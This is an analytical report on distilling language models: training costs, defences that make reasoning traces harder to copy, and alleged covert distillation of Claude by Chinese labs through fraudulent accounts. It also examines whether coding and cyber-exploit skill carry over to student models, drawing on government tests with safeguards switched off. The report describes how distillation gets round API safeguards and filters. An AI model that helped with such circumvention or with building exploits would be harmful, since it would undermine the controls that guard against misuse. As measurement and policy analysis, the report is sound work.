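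The company estimates a ninefold saving in compute if the traces already exist and about a thirtyfold saving if the teacher has to write them. Both figures cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. If the first 400,000 examples are included, the saving is only three to four times by the company's own numbers. The compute estimate also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the company actually used Qwen3-8B, the finished model that Alibaba had made from the same base, because it worked slightly better. The run therefore shows that a base model can acquire the skills of a finished model of its own size with little compute, but it gives little evidence about distilling a large teacher into a smaller model.

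In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70, and the company estimates that teaching the copy took 50 to 100 times less compute. It says most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, which the copy could skip.

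The technique has spread quickly among open-weight developers. Alibaba used it for Qwen3, Xiaomi for MiMo and Zhipu for GLM-5, according to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. Smaller groups can use it too. LMSYS announced in July that Miles, an open training framework, now includes it (*OPD Support in Miles*, 2026). The trial run used one machine with eight GPUs and trained a Qwen3.5 model to reason more briefly without losing performance.

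### What summaries and bare answers teach

A distiller without access to the weights can still get something from an API. To measure how much, Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on solutions to school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The open teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so Llama was learning from R1 indirectly.

| Training text | Student's accuracy |
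|---|---|
| None | 0.76% |
| Final answers only | 3.43% |
| Outputs of commercial models | 52% to 55% |
| Full traces of the open teacher | About 57% |

Final answers alone barely helped here. Griot and colleagues found that leaving out the reasoning hurt much less, but they used a stronger student and many medical exam questions, which a model can often answer from memory. A small model is unlikely to solve a word problem with several steps unless it writes them out.

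The commercial models' outputs did nearly as well as the open traces. The paper calls those outputs summaries in one place and traces in another, so it is unclear how much the companies had removed. Even a short summary can contain every step of the solution to a school problem, but a summary of a long olympiad solution leaves out the failed attempts and checks, which the OpenThoughts experiments suggest student models need. Hiding traces therefore probably protects hard reasoning better than this table implies, though summaries may still reveal some of it.

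### Traces made harder to learn from

Some researchers have tried to keep reasoning traces visible to users while making them worse training data. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui et al., 2025) proposes a method called PART, which deletes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. People can easily follow a lemma stated before its proof, but a model that learns to write in that order has to guess the conclusion before working through the steps.

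A small model rewrites the traces, which adds about 4% to the computation. In a survey with 31 completed questionnaires, most readers judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.88% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 54.17% for one trained on the originals, a difference of about two problems out of 30. The student still scored well above what NovaSky and the s1 team measured for the chat version of the same Qwen model before any such training.

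Other defences alter the teacher's choice of words as it writes. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the teacher away from tokens that would help a student's training most. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, Product-of-Experts (PoE), which blends the teacher's probability for each token with that of a small model:

p_released ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_small^γ

γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.8 while the small model gives it 0.2. With γ at 0.65, the first token's probability in the released text falls to about 0.40. The defence therefore suppresses tokens that are likely under the teacher but not under a weak model.

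The researchers tested both defences on two versions of the student. One treated all the teacher's traces alike, and the other gave more weight to the traces that helped it most. These are the GSM8K results:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | About 57% | 56.7% | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
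| PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

Against the more selective student, ADS lowered both the teacher's and the student's accuracy by five points. PoE lowered the teacher's by six and the student's by seven. Honest customers would get a model degraded almost as much as the copy, and would wait longer for it. The test allowed the student only one simple adjustment and no new queries, so a determined distiller would probably do better.

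Ma and colleagues reported a much larger effect from rewriting traces, which cut the student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% and slightly improved the teacher. Allouah and colleagues examined the published training data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. A student trained on these traces learns from little more than final answers, so its low score is what we would expect from the earlier comparison.

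None of these defences can protect a published model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them.

### The February 2026 allegations

If a company secretly distils a closed model and publishes the result, the first strong open model may arrive sooner. Two accusations of covert distillation from 2026 stand out.

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to improve their own models. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

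| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

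Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, which it bases on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It published totals and described this evidence, but released no logs that an outsider could check. Its broader claim, that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, has even less public support, because the post includes no measurement of what any model gained. The alleged DeepSeek traffic amounts to less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, but a thousand were enough for s1, so the totals alone don't show whether the claim is true.

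Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with all three companies and supports export controls on AI chips, which it says such campaigns undermine. It calls distillation itself widely used and legitimate. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, placed the accusation within a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The Chinese government has dismissed similar complaints from American companies as groundless, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

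### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released a preview of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it claimed that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* also quotes his allegation that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. According to The Insider, Kratsios praised lawful distillation for making smaller, more efficient models.

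He did not say what the information was. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

The public evidence is that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Users shared a screenshot of it doing so, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an analysis in which a notable share of its answers made the same claim. This suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude. It doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately. DeepSeek says that R1's base model also picked up answers by OpenAI's models from ordinary web pages.

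Sceptics also questioned the timing. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* dates Fable's public release to 1 July and mentions doubts that 15 days was long enough for large-scale distillation. The window may have been longer, since Anthropic had published a system card covering Fable 5 on 9 June. Fifteen days is far too short for Fable to have shaped most of K3's training, which counts against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. But it could be enough for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, given that Bespoke Labs had a finished student model two days after R1's release.

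Moonshot, Anthropic and the Chinese embassy had not commented officially when ASCII.jp published its report. China's Ministry of Commerce later issued a statement, archived by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which describes it as the government's first direct response. The ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, which is somewhat at odds with the denial.

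## From solving set problems to working on real software

Most of the traffic that Anthropic complained about involved coding and tool use rather than competition mathematics. A mathematics problem comes with everything needed to solve it, and a single trace contains the whole solution. But repairing a large program means finding the right file, running the code, reading the error messages and often abandoning the first idea. A language model that works this way is an agent. It writes a command, a program called a harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before writing the next command.

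The full record of such a session is called a trajectory, and trajectory distillation trains a student on a teacher's trajectories. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) found in *SERA* that an average trajectory, scaled to 32,000 tokens, had 35 turns. The model wrote only about 7,700 of those tokens, roughly the length of one of DeepSeek's code traces. The rest was mostly file contents, test results and error messages, so a student has to learn how to react to text that its teacher did not write.

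More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time (an invented figure) and can't recover from a mistake. It would finish 90% of five-step tasks but only 49% of 35-step ones. Real agents do recover, but student models trained by imitation get little practice at it.

Good software tasks are also harder to collect. A program can check a mathematics answer by comparing two numbers, but it can only test a repair inside a working copy of the software, with the right versions of everything the software depends on. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) estimates that the older method, which stores a separate copy for each task, would need 50 to 150 terabytes for 50,000 tasks.

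### Faults in the usual test

Papers on coding agents mostly report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the project's code and writes a patch (a set of line edits). The patch passes if the project's tests then succeed.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

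Bad tests push scores down and leaked problems push them up, so a score of 54% doesn't mean a model would fix 54% of real bugs. The benchmark is also narrow, since 231 of its 500 problems come from one project, the web framework Django. Scores also depend heavily on how much text the model can hold at once. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Mistral's Devstral-Small-2 scores 50.0% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 68.0% with 256,000. These weaknesses affect all the SWE-bench scores below, though they have less effect on comparisons within one team's tests.

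### From a broken program to a training example

Trajectory distillation starts with a task and a place to run it. To make tasks, Yang and colleagues had an agent install 128 Python projects, then introduced bugs, for example by having a language model rewrite a function or by undoing an earlier repair. A change that made a passing test fail became a task, and a language model wrote a matching bug report. This produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

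The teacher then attempts the tasks while the harness records everything. Yang and colleagues used a closed teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stopped each attempt after 75 steps. The model succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts.

Yang and colleagues then kept only attempts that passed the tests, and no more than three per task, because tasks the teacher solved repeatedly made the student worse. That left 5,016 trajectories.

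SERA, a project of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does without tests. The teacher gets a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, makes some change, and writes a description of what it changed. In a second attempt it sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The filter compares the two patches:

r = (lines of the first patch that also appear in the second) / (lines of the first patch)

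If the first patch has eight lines and the second contains six of them, r is 0.75. The method works on any code, including code with no tests, but two matching patches can both be wrong.

Checking did not matter much. Shen and colleagues trained students on trajectories that met different thresholds for r, including none, and found no significant difference with up to 7,400 trajectories (p = 0.066). Because that p-value is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, checking may still have a small benefit. They suspect that students first learn to find their way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, which even a failed attempt can teach, and that correctness may matter more later.

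The last step is the training itself. It uses the same loss as trace distillation, with a switch m for each token:

L = −[m₁ ln p(y₁ | x) + m₂ ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + mₙ ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

As *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) sets out, m is 1 for the agent's reasoning and commands and 0 for whatever the computer returned. The student still reads the computer's output, but training doesn't teach it to predict that output. An invented example shows how much difference the switch makes:

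| Part of the trajectory | Tokens | Loss per token | m | Counted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 18 |
| Command to open a file | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Contents of the file | 300 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's edit | 40 | 0.6 | 1 | 24 |

The counted loss is 47. Without the switch it would be 407, and 88% of that would come from guessing the file's contents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model trained without the switch learns to invent a tool's results instead of calling the tool, even as the loss keeps falling smoothly. *SWE-Lego* (2026) also switches off the loss on the teacher's faulty commands, but leaves them in the text so that the student sees how the teacher recovered. This raised the score on its coding test by more than two points.

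### What the students cost

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extended the OpenThoughts method for reasoning data to agents. They combined bugs from SWE-smith, their own tasks based on GitHub issues, and questions from two Stack Exchange forums, one on everyday computer use and one on a cryptocurrency. They had GLM-4.7, an open model from Zhipu, attempt the tasks, and kept trajectories with at least five turns.

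| Student | Teacher | Base model | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B (SWE-smith) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| SERA-32B, 32,000-token limit | GLM-4.6, open | Qwen3-32B | 25,224 | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | GLM-4.7, open | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | 29.1% | 54.0% |

SERA-32B scored 54.2% with a 64,000-token limit. The second and third students started from the same base model, and their "before" scores differ because the test conditions were different.

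SERA's headline price of $2,000 is what it cost to overtake earlier fully open models, which scored about 42%. The final model used 25,224 trajectories, which would cost about $4,300 at the paper's price of 17 cents each, including training. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* reports Ai2's range of $400 to $12,000, depending on the level of performance. The SERA paper's estimates for matching Devstral-Small-2 vary from $6,000 to $47,000 in different places, and all are extrapolated from smaller runs.

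None of these sums includes failed work. Dettmers (2026), one of SERA's researchers, says the team first tried two other ways of generating data and later had 96 GPUs available.

SWE-smith's student probably cost more. Shen and colleagues estimate that each Claude 3.7 attempt cost about 41 cents, not counting the bug report or training. At that rate, the 17,906 attempts cost around $7,400, most of it spent on attempts that failed. Raoof and colleagues give no total, but if their teacher cost as much per trajectory as SERA's, 100,000 trajectories would have cost about $11,000 to generate.

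A small budget goes a long way at first. These are SERA's results with a smaller teacher, GLM-4.5-Air:

| Trajectories | Cost through the teacher's API | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.4% |
| 400 | $37 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $138 | 38.9% |
| 7,400 | $679 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $1,469 | 46.6% |

The first 400 trajectories raised the score by nine points. Between 7,400 and 16,000, each extra point took about 3,300 more.

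But training on a small set can improve one skill at the expense of another. According to the model card for OpenThoughts-Agent's *OpenThinkerAgent-32B-SFT-1K*, training on 1,000 trajectories lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 26.7% to 19.0% on a 100-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified, but raised it from 13.7% to 21.0% on a set of command-line tasks.

### Open teachers and visible reasoning

For agents too, a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good teacher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5-Air perform about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, but when students were trained on almost 5,000 trajectories from each, Claude's student scored 30.0% and GLM's scored 38.5%. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning. When they deleted that reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the commands, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly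 below the untrained base. The 23.0% comes from a single run, but the 18-point gap is far larger than the usual variation of 0.5 to 3 points between runs.

Raoof and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter students on 10,000 trajectories from each of several teachers. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Teacher | Student on the SWE-bench sample | Student on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
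|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, closed | 21.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of these models on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student. Raoof and colleagues don't explain why, though missing reasoning is an obvious possible cause, since OpenAI hides its closed models' reasoning traces. The order of the three open teachers is less certain. GLM-4.7's lead on Terminal-Bench is less than one task, and it came third on the SWE-bench sample.

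Closed teachers can also work well. A model trained with SERA's method on about 5,300 trajectories from Claude 4 Sonnet scored 48.5% at the 64,000-token limit, not far below SERA-32B, which was trained on almost five times as many. But a developer who wants to copy an agent's skill no longer needs a closed teacher.

### How far behind the students are

No common test appears to cover both these students and the strongest models of late 2026, so any comparison is indirect. In Yang and colleagues' table, the first closed model to score above 54% on SWE-bench Verified is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 58.2%. By that measure, SERA-32B was 11 months behind the closed frontier when it came out in January 2026, and OpenThinkerAgent-32B was 16 months behind in June. Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on a different measure, but it is so much shorter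 that it suggests cheaply trained students trail the best open models by most of a year or more.

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a better result for a student of similar size. Its Scale-SWE agent, built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 22.0% to 64.0%, above Claude 3.7. OpenThinkerAgent also lags partly because Raoof and colleagues kept Qwen3 as their base after Qwen3.5 came out, to keep their experiments comparable.

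The students' skills are also narrow. When Raoof and colleagues ran SERA-32B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 9.7%, two tasks more than Qwen3-32B without the extra training. OpenThinkerAgent-32B, which was trained on command-line tasks, scored 26.2%. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Terminal-32B on 264,000 examples using a similar pipeline, described in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and it scored 25.1%. Small changes in its environment can also cause SERA to make mistakes. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, it sometimes tries to call a "submit" tool that exists only in the harness it was trained with.

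SWE-smith's student model often failed by repeating itself, which fits the weakness of imitation. In more than a quarter of its trajectories, it used the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, mostly to page through a file, compared with less than 4% for its teacher, Claude. Trajectories with such a run failed 89% of the time. When the student finished on its own instead of hitting a limit, it was right 60% of the time, close to Claude's 63%.

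### Size, environments and reinforcement learning

Nobody has divided the remaining distance into shares, but the experiments give some idea of each part.

A student model's size considerably affects how well it performs. OpenThoughts trained 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter students on the same 100,000 trajectories. The smaller one scored 38.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, 15 points below the larger one on both. Some of that gap may be due to training the smaller model in a format without reasoning. *SWE-Dev* (2025) also found that larger models gain more from additional trajectories. GLM-4.6, which has 357 billion parameters, scored 60.8% under the same conditions in which its student SERA-32B scored 49.5%. Kimi K3 is almost eight times the size of GLM-4.6.

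The supply of tasks and environments may matter as much. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, and the student models trained on them scored from 0% to 32% on the SWE-bench sample. Adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping beyond about 31,600 trajectories, but adding rewritten versions of the scarcest tasks kept raising scores up to 100,000 trajectories. In the reasoning experiments, by contrast, repeated answers to the same questions had been a good substitute for new questions.

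*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* attributes Scale-SWE's result to real tasks, which it calls inherently more effective than synthetic ones. It cites the slightly worse performance of a model trained on SWE-smith's large synthetic set than of one trained on a smaller real set. But SWE-smith's tasks ranked first among Raoof and colleagues' 95 sources, so "inherently" is too strong.

Reinforcement learning can improve a student beyond what it learned by imitation, though the OpenThoughts team tried this only at 8 billion parameters. For a student already trained on 10,000 trajectories, 46 hours of reinforcement learning on 24 GPUs raised the score on the SWE-bench sample from 23.7% to 35.7%. The best training problems were short programming puzzles with automatic tests, so set problems can improve a model's work on real software once it knows how to act as an agent. Reinforcement learning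 did not improve a Qwen3-8B with no prior training on trajectories, which almost never succeeded. Across seven benchmarks, the student trained with reinforcement learning averaged 27.9%, against 27.4% for one that had only imitated 100,000 trajectories.

Imitation is a much cheaper way than reinforcement learning to reach a level that some open model already has. Shen and colleagues calculate that SkyRL-Agent, trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen3-32B, cost $9,202 to reach 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and that SERA's method reaches the same score for $352. They expect this advantage to disappear at the frontier, where there is no stronger teacher to copy. Their student models matched or slightly beat the teacher only after training on a single project's code, and the lead on Django was about one point, which is within the noise.

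## Whether cyber skill passes along with coding skill

The students in the coding experiments learned to repair software. Attacking software also requires an agent to read unfamiliar code, run commands, interpret errors and try again, so distillation that passes on coding skill could plausibly pass on cyber skill too. The claim about API controls depends on this. But students can also learn very narrowly. SERA-32B got much better at repairing software but hardly any better at command-line tasks.

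### What the cyber tests measure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one.

CyberGym consists of 1,507 tasks about known vulnerabilities. At the benchmark's Level 1, according to the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, the model gets a brief description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. News reports often make the test sound harder. For example, CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, writes that it tests whether a model can review code, identify security flaws and confirm that they are real. Searching code for a flaw that nobody has described is a different task, and most of the results are worthless. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis from an Italian company, cites the CyberGym paper's finding that 759 crashes yielded 9 confirmed new vulnerabilities after human review.

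CyberGym scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tests its GLM models in a general coding harness. Security companies have run the same models in agent systems of their own:

| Model | Z.ai's test | Security company's system |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | 84.0% (Tencent) |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 93.6% (NSFOCUS) |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 95.0% (NSFOCUS) |

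These are vendors' reports on their own products, though Tencent (2026) corrected its procedure after noticing that its agent had been getting feedback from the repaired version of the program. GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 shrinks from seven points to about one in NSFOCUS's system, so a difference of a few points between two models on CyberGym means little.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests later stages of an attack than CyberGym does. It uses 41 vulnerabilities from after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The score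 is the share of available markers that the model reaches, so a model that reached half of the markers on every task would score 50% even if it never achieved arbitrary code execution.

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to reach the end alone, so the test measures planning and persistence as well as technical skill. It's easier than a real attack because the network has no defenders, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers made sure that a path to the end exists.

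### Kimi K3's uneven results

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They ran only a selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

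| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the last column shows what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer can get.

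K3's failure on all 41 tasks is unlikely to be bad luck. If it could run its own code in 7% of attempts, it would fail all 41 about one time in 20, so its true rate is probably below 7%.

K3 did better on the network attack, finishing all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

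Measured by the average step reached, K3 also closed more of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading models on this test, about a third compared with 15% on ExploitBench. This may be because a long network attack resembles ordinary agent work, with many commands and a lot of output to read, whereas a V8 exploit requires specialised knowledge of how a program uses memory. Two tests are limited evidence, but the results suggest that coding practice helps with some kinds of attack much more than others.

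### The filtered-data explanation

K3 did far better on ordinary coding tests, coming within a few points of the leading US models. The Decoder suggests an explanation that relies on the White House's unproven allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Those answers would contain little advanced offensive material, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it. K3 would then have picked up Claude's coding skill but not its skill at building exploits.

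The article adds that the government results support this reading, because the institutes had to switch off safeguards to reveal the closed models' full cyber skill. That shows only that the skill is hard to reach through a public API, and the results would look the same even if Moonshot had never used Claude.

The explanation works only if Claude's answers made up enough of K3's training to shape what it can do, the classifiers kept offensive material out of those answers, and Moonshot added little cyber training from elsewhere. If the last condition holds, it is enough to explain the low score by itself, because a model given little practice at exploits will be poor at them wherever its coding data came from. The classifiers can explain at most why one convenient source of practice was missing.

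Another possibility is that the open models were weaker at coding than their published scores suggested. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 provide evidence for this. They included PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 as a share of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
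| SWE-bench Verified (public coding test) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 93% |
| PortBench (unpublished coding test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 53% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 53% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 70.5 | 56% |

GLM-5.2 was no further behind GPT-5.5 on the cyber tests than on coding problems that its developer could not have trained on, so its cyber scores need no separate explanation, at least in this comparison. Its scores do need one when compared with those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. GLM-5.2 reached 52% of that model's score on PortBench and 37% on ExploitBench. This is a rough check because percentages on different tests are not really on the same scale, and the results may be different for K3.

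GLM-5.1 may be a counterexample. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, on a private test of finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The paper disputes the claim in an April 2026 White House memorandum that covertly distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. If GLM-5.1 was distilled from Opus, a student of a filtered API became better at attacks than its teacher. But the allegation is unproven, outsiders can't inspect the test, and Opus would lose points on any task that its safeguards blocked.

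### GLM-5.3 and deliberate practice

The best evidence on cyber training comes from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model and that every improvement comes from post-training, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them.

Z.ai gave the model a larger and more varied set of environments, the simulated workspaces where an agent attempts tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the coding tasks resembled long engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was still as good. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build many of them.

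The model card's comparison table lists the Claude model as Fable 5, but CNA attributes the cyber scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
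| CyberGym | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

K3 and GLM-5.3 both score about 21 points higher than GLM-5.2 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. On ExploitBench, K3 scores 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, while GLM-5.3 scores 30 points higher. A coding score is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability to build exploits, since two models with similar coding scores can differ greatly in that ability. The difference is much smaller on CyberGym, where K3 and GLM-5.3 are less than five points apart.

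The match in coding is not perfect. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 leads all open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder version of the command-line test, so K3 may be somewhat weaker than the first two rows suggest. However, the two models tied on the general index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company.

GLM-5.3 apparently got deliberate cyber training that K3 didn't. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's card could give the impression that exploit skill simply grew out of better programming, because it calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* agrees with Axios that the company added cyber tasks on purpose,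 but says it hadn't intended the model's skill at building exploits to more than double.

The surprise was therefore that practice at finding flaws carried over to exploiting them, and those two skills are much more closely related than ordinary programming and attacks. Some of the training may even have rewarded exploits directly, since the same article attributes the gain to the model pursuing rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities. That would make the gap between what the model practiced and what it learned to do smaller still.

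GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 in both its coding tasks and its security tasks, so it doesn't show how much the extra coding practice contributed. Only a training run with one set of tasks and not the other could separate their effects. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't rule out that some of it came from closed models. If some did, the classifiers failed to keep the model from learning to build exploits. If none did, the model learned to build them without a closed teacher. Either way, the filtered-data explanation looks weak as a general rule, though it could still be right about K3.

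### How far other testers agree

The 54.4% is Z.ai's own figure. The card's scores for GLM-5.2 and K3 are identical to those The Decoder took from the government assessment, so Z.ai may have copied them and run only GLM-5.3 itself. The 24.4% and 54.4% scores could then come from different testers using different settings. For example, Z.ai credits a task with every capability the model showed in any of three revisions, which gives higher scores than averaging would. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's own version of the benchmark and 24% in the joint assessment. Such differences could account for part of the 30-point increase, but hardly for most of it.

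CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet on cyber tasks, about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry estimates six to seven months, using a different index. CAISI's finding confirms the order of the models in Z.ai's table, with GLM-5.3 above K3 and below the best closed models. It doesn't confirm the 54.4% score, since agreement on the order is weaker evidence than agreement on a score.

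Tests by Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, come closer to confirming Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference is well within chance. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview's overall score on the benchmark at 57.2%, so Z.ai's figure for a model of about the same strength is believable.

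The contrast with K3 also holds here. K3 failed all 41 tasks, and a model that succeeded in 12% of attempts would have about one chance in 200 of doing the same. Anthropic and the government institutes may have run the benchmark differently, but the difference in settings would need to have a large effect to explain that result.

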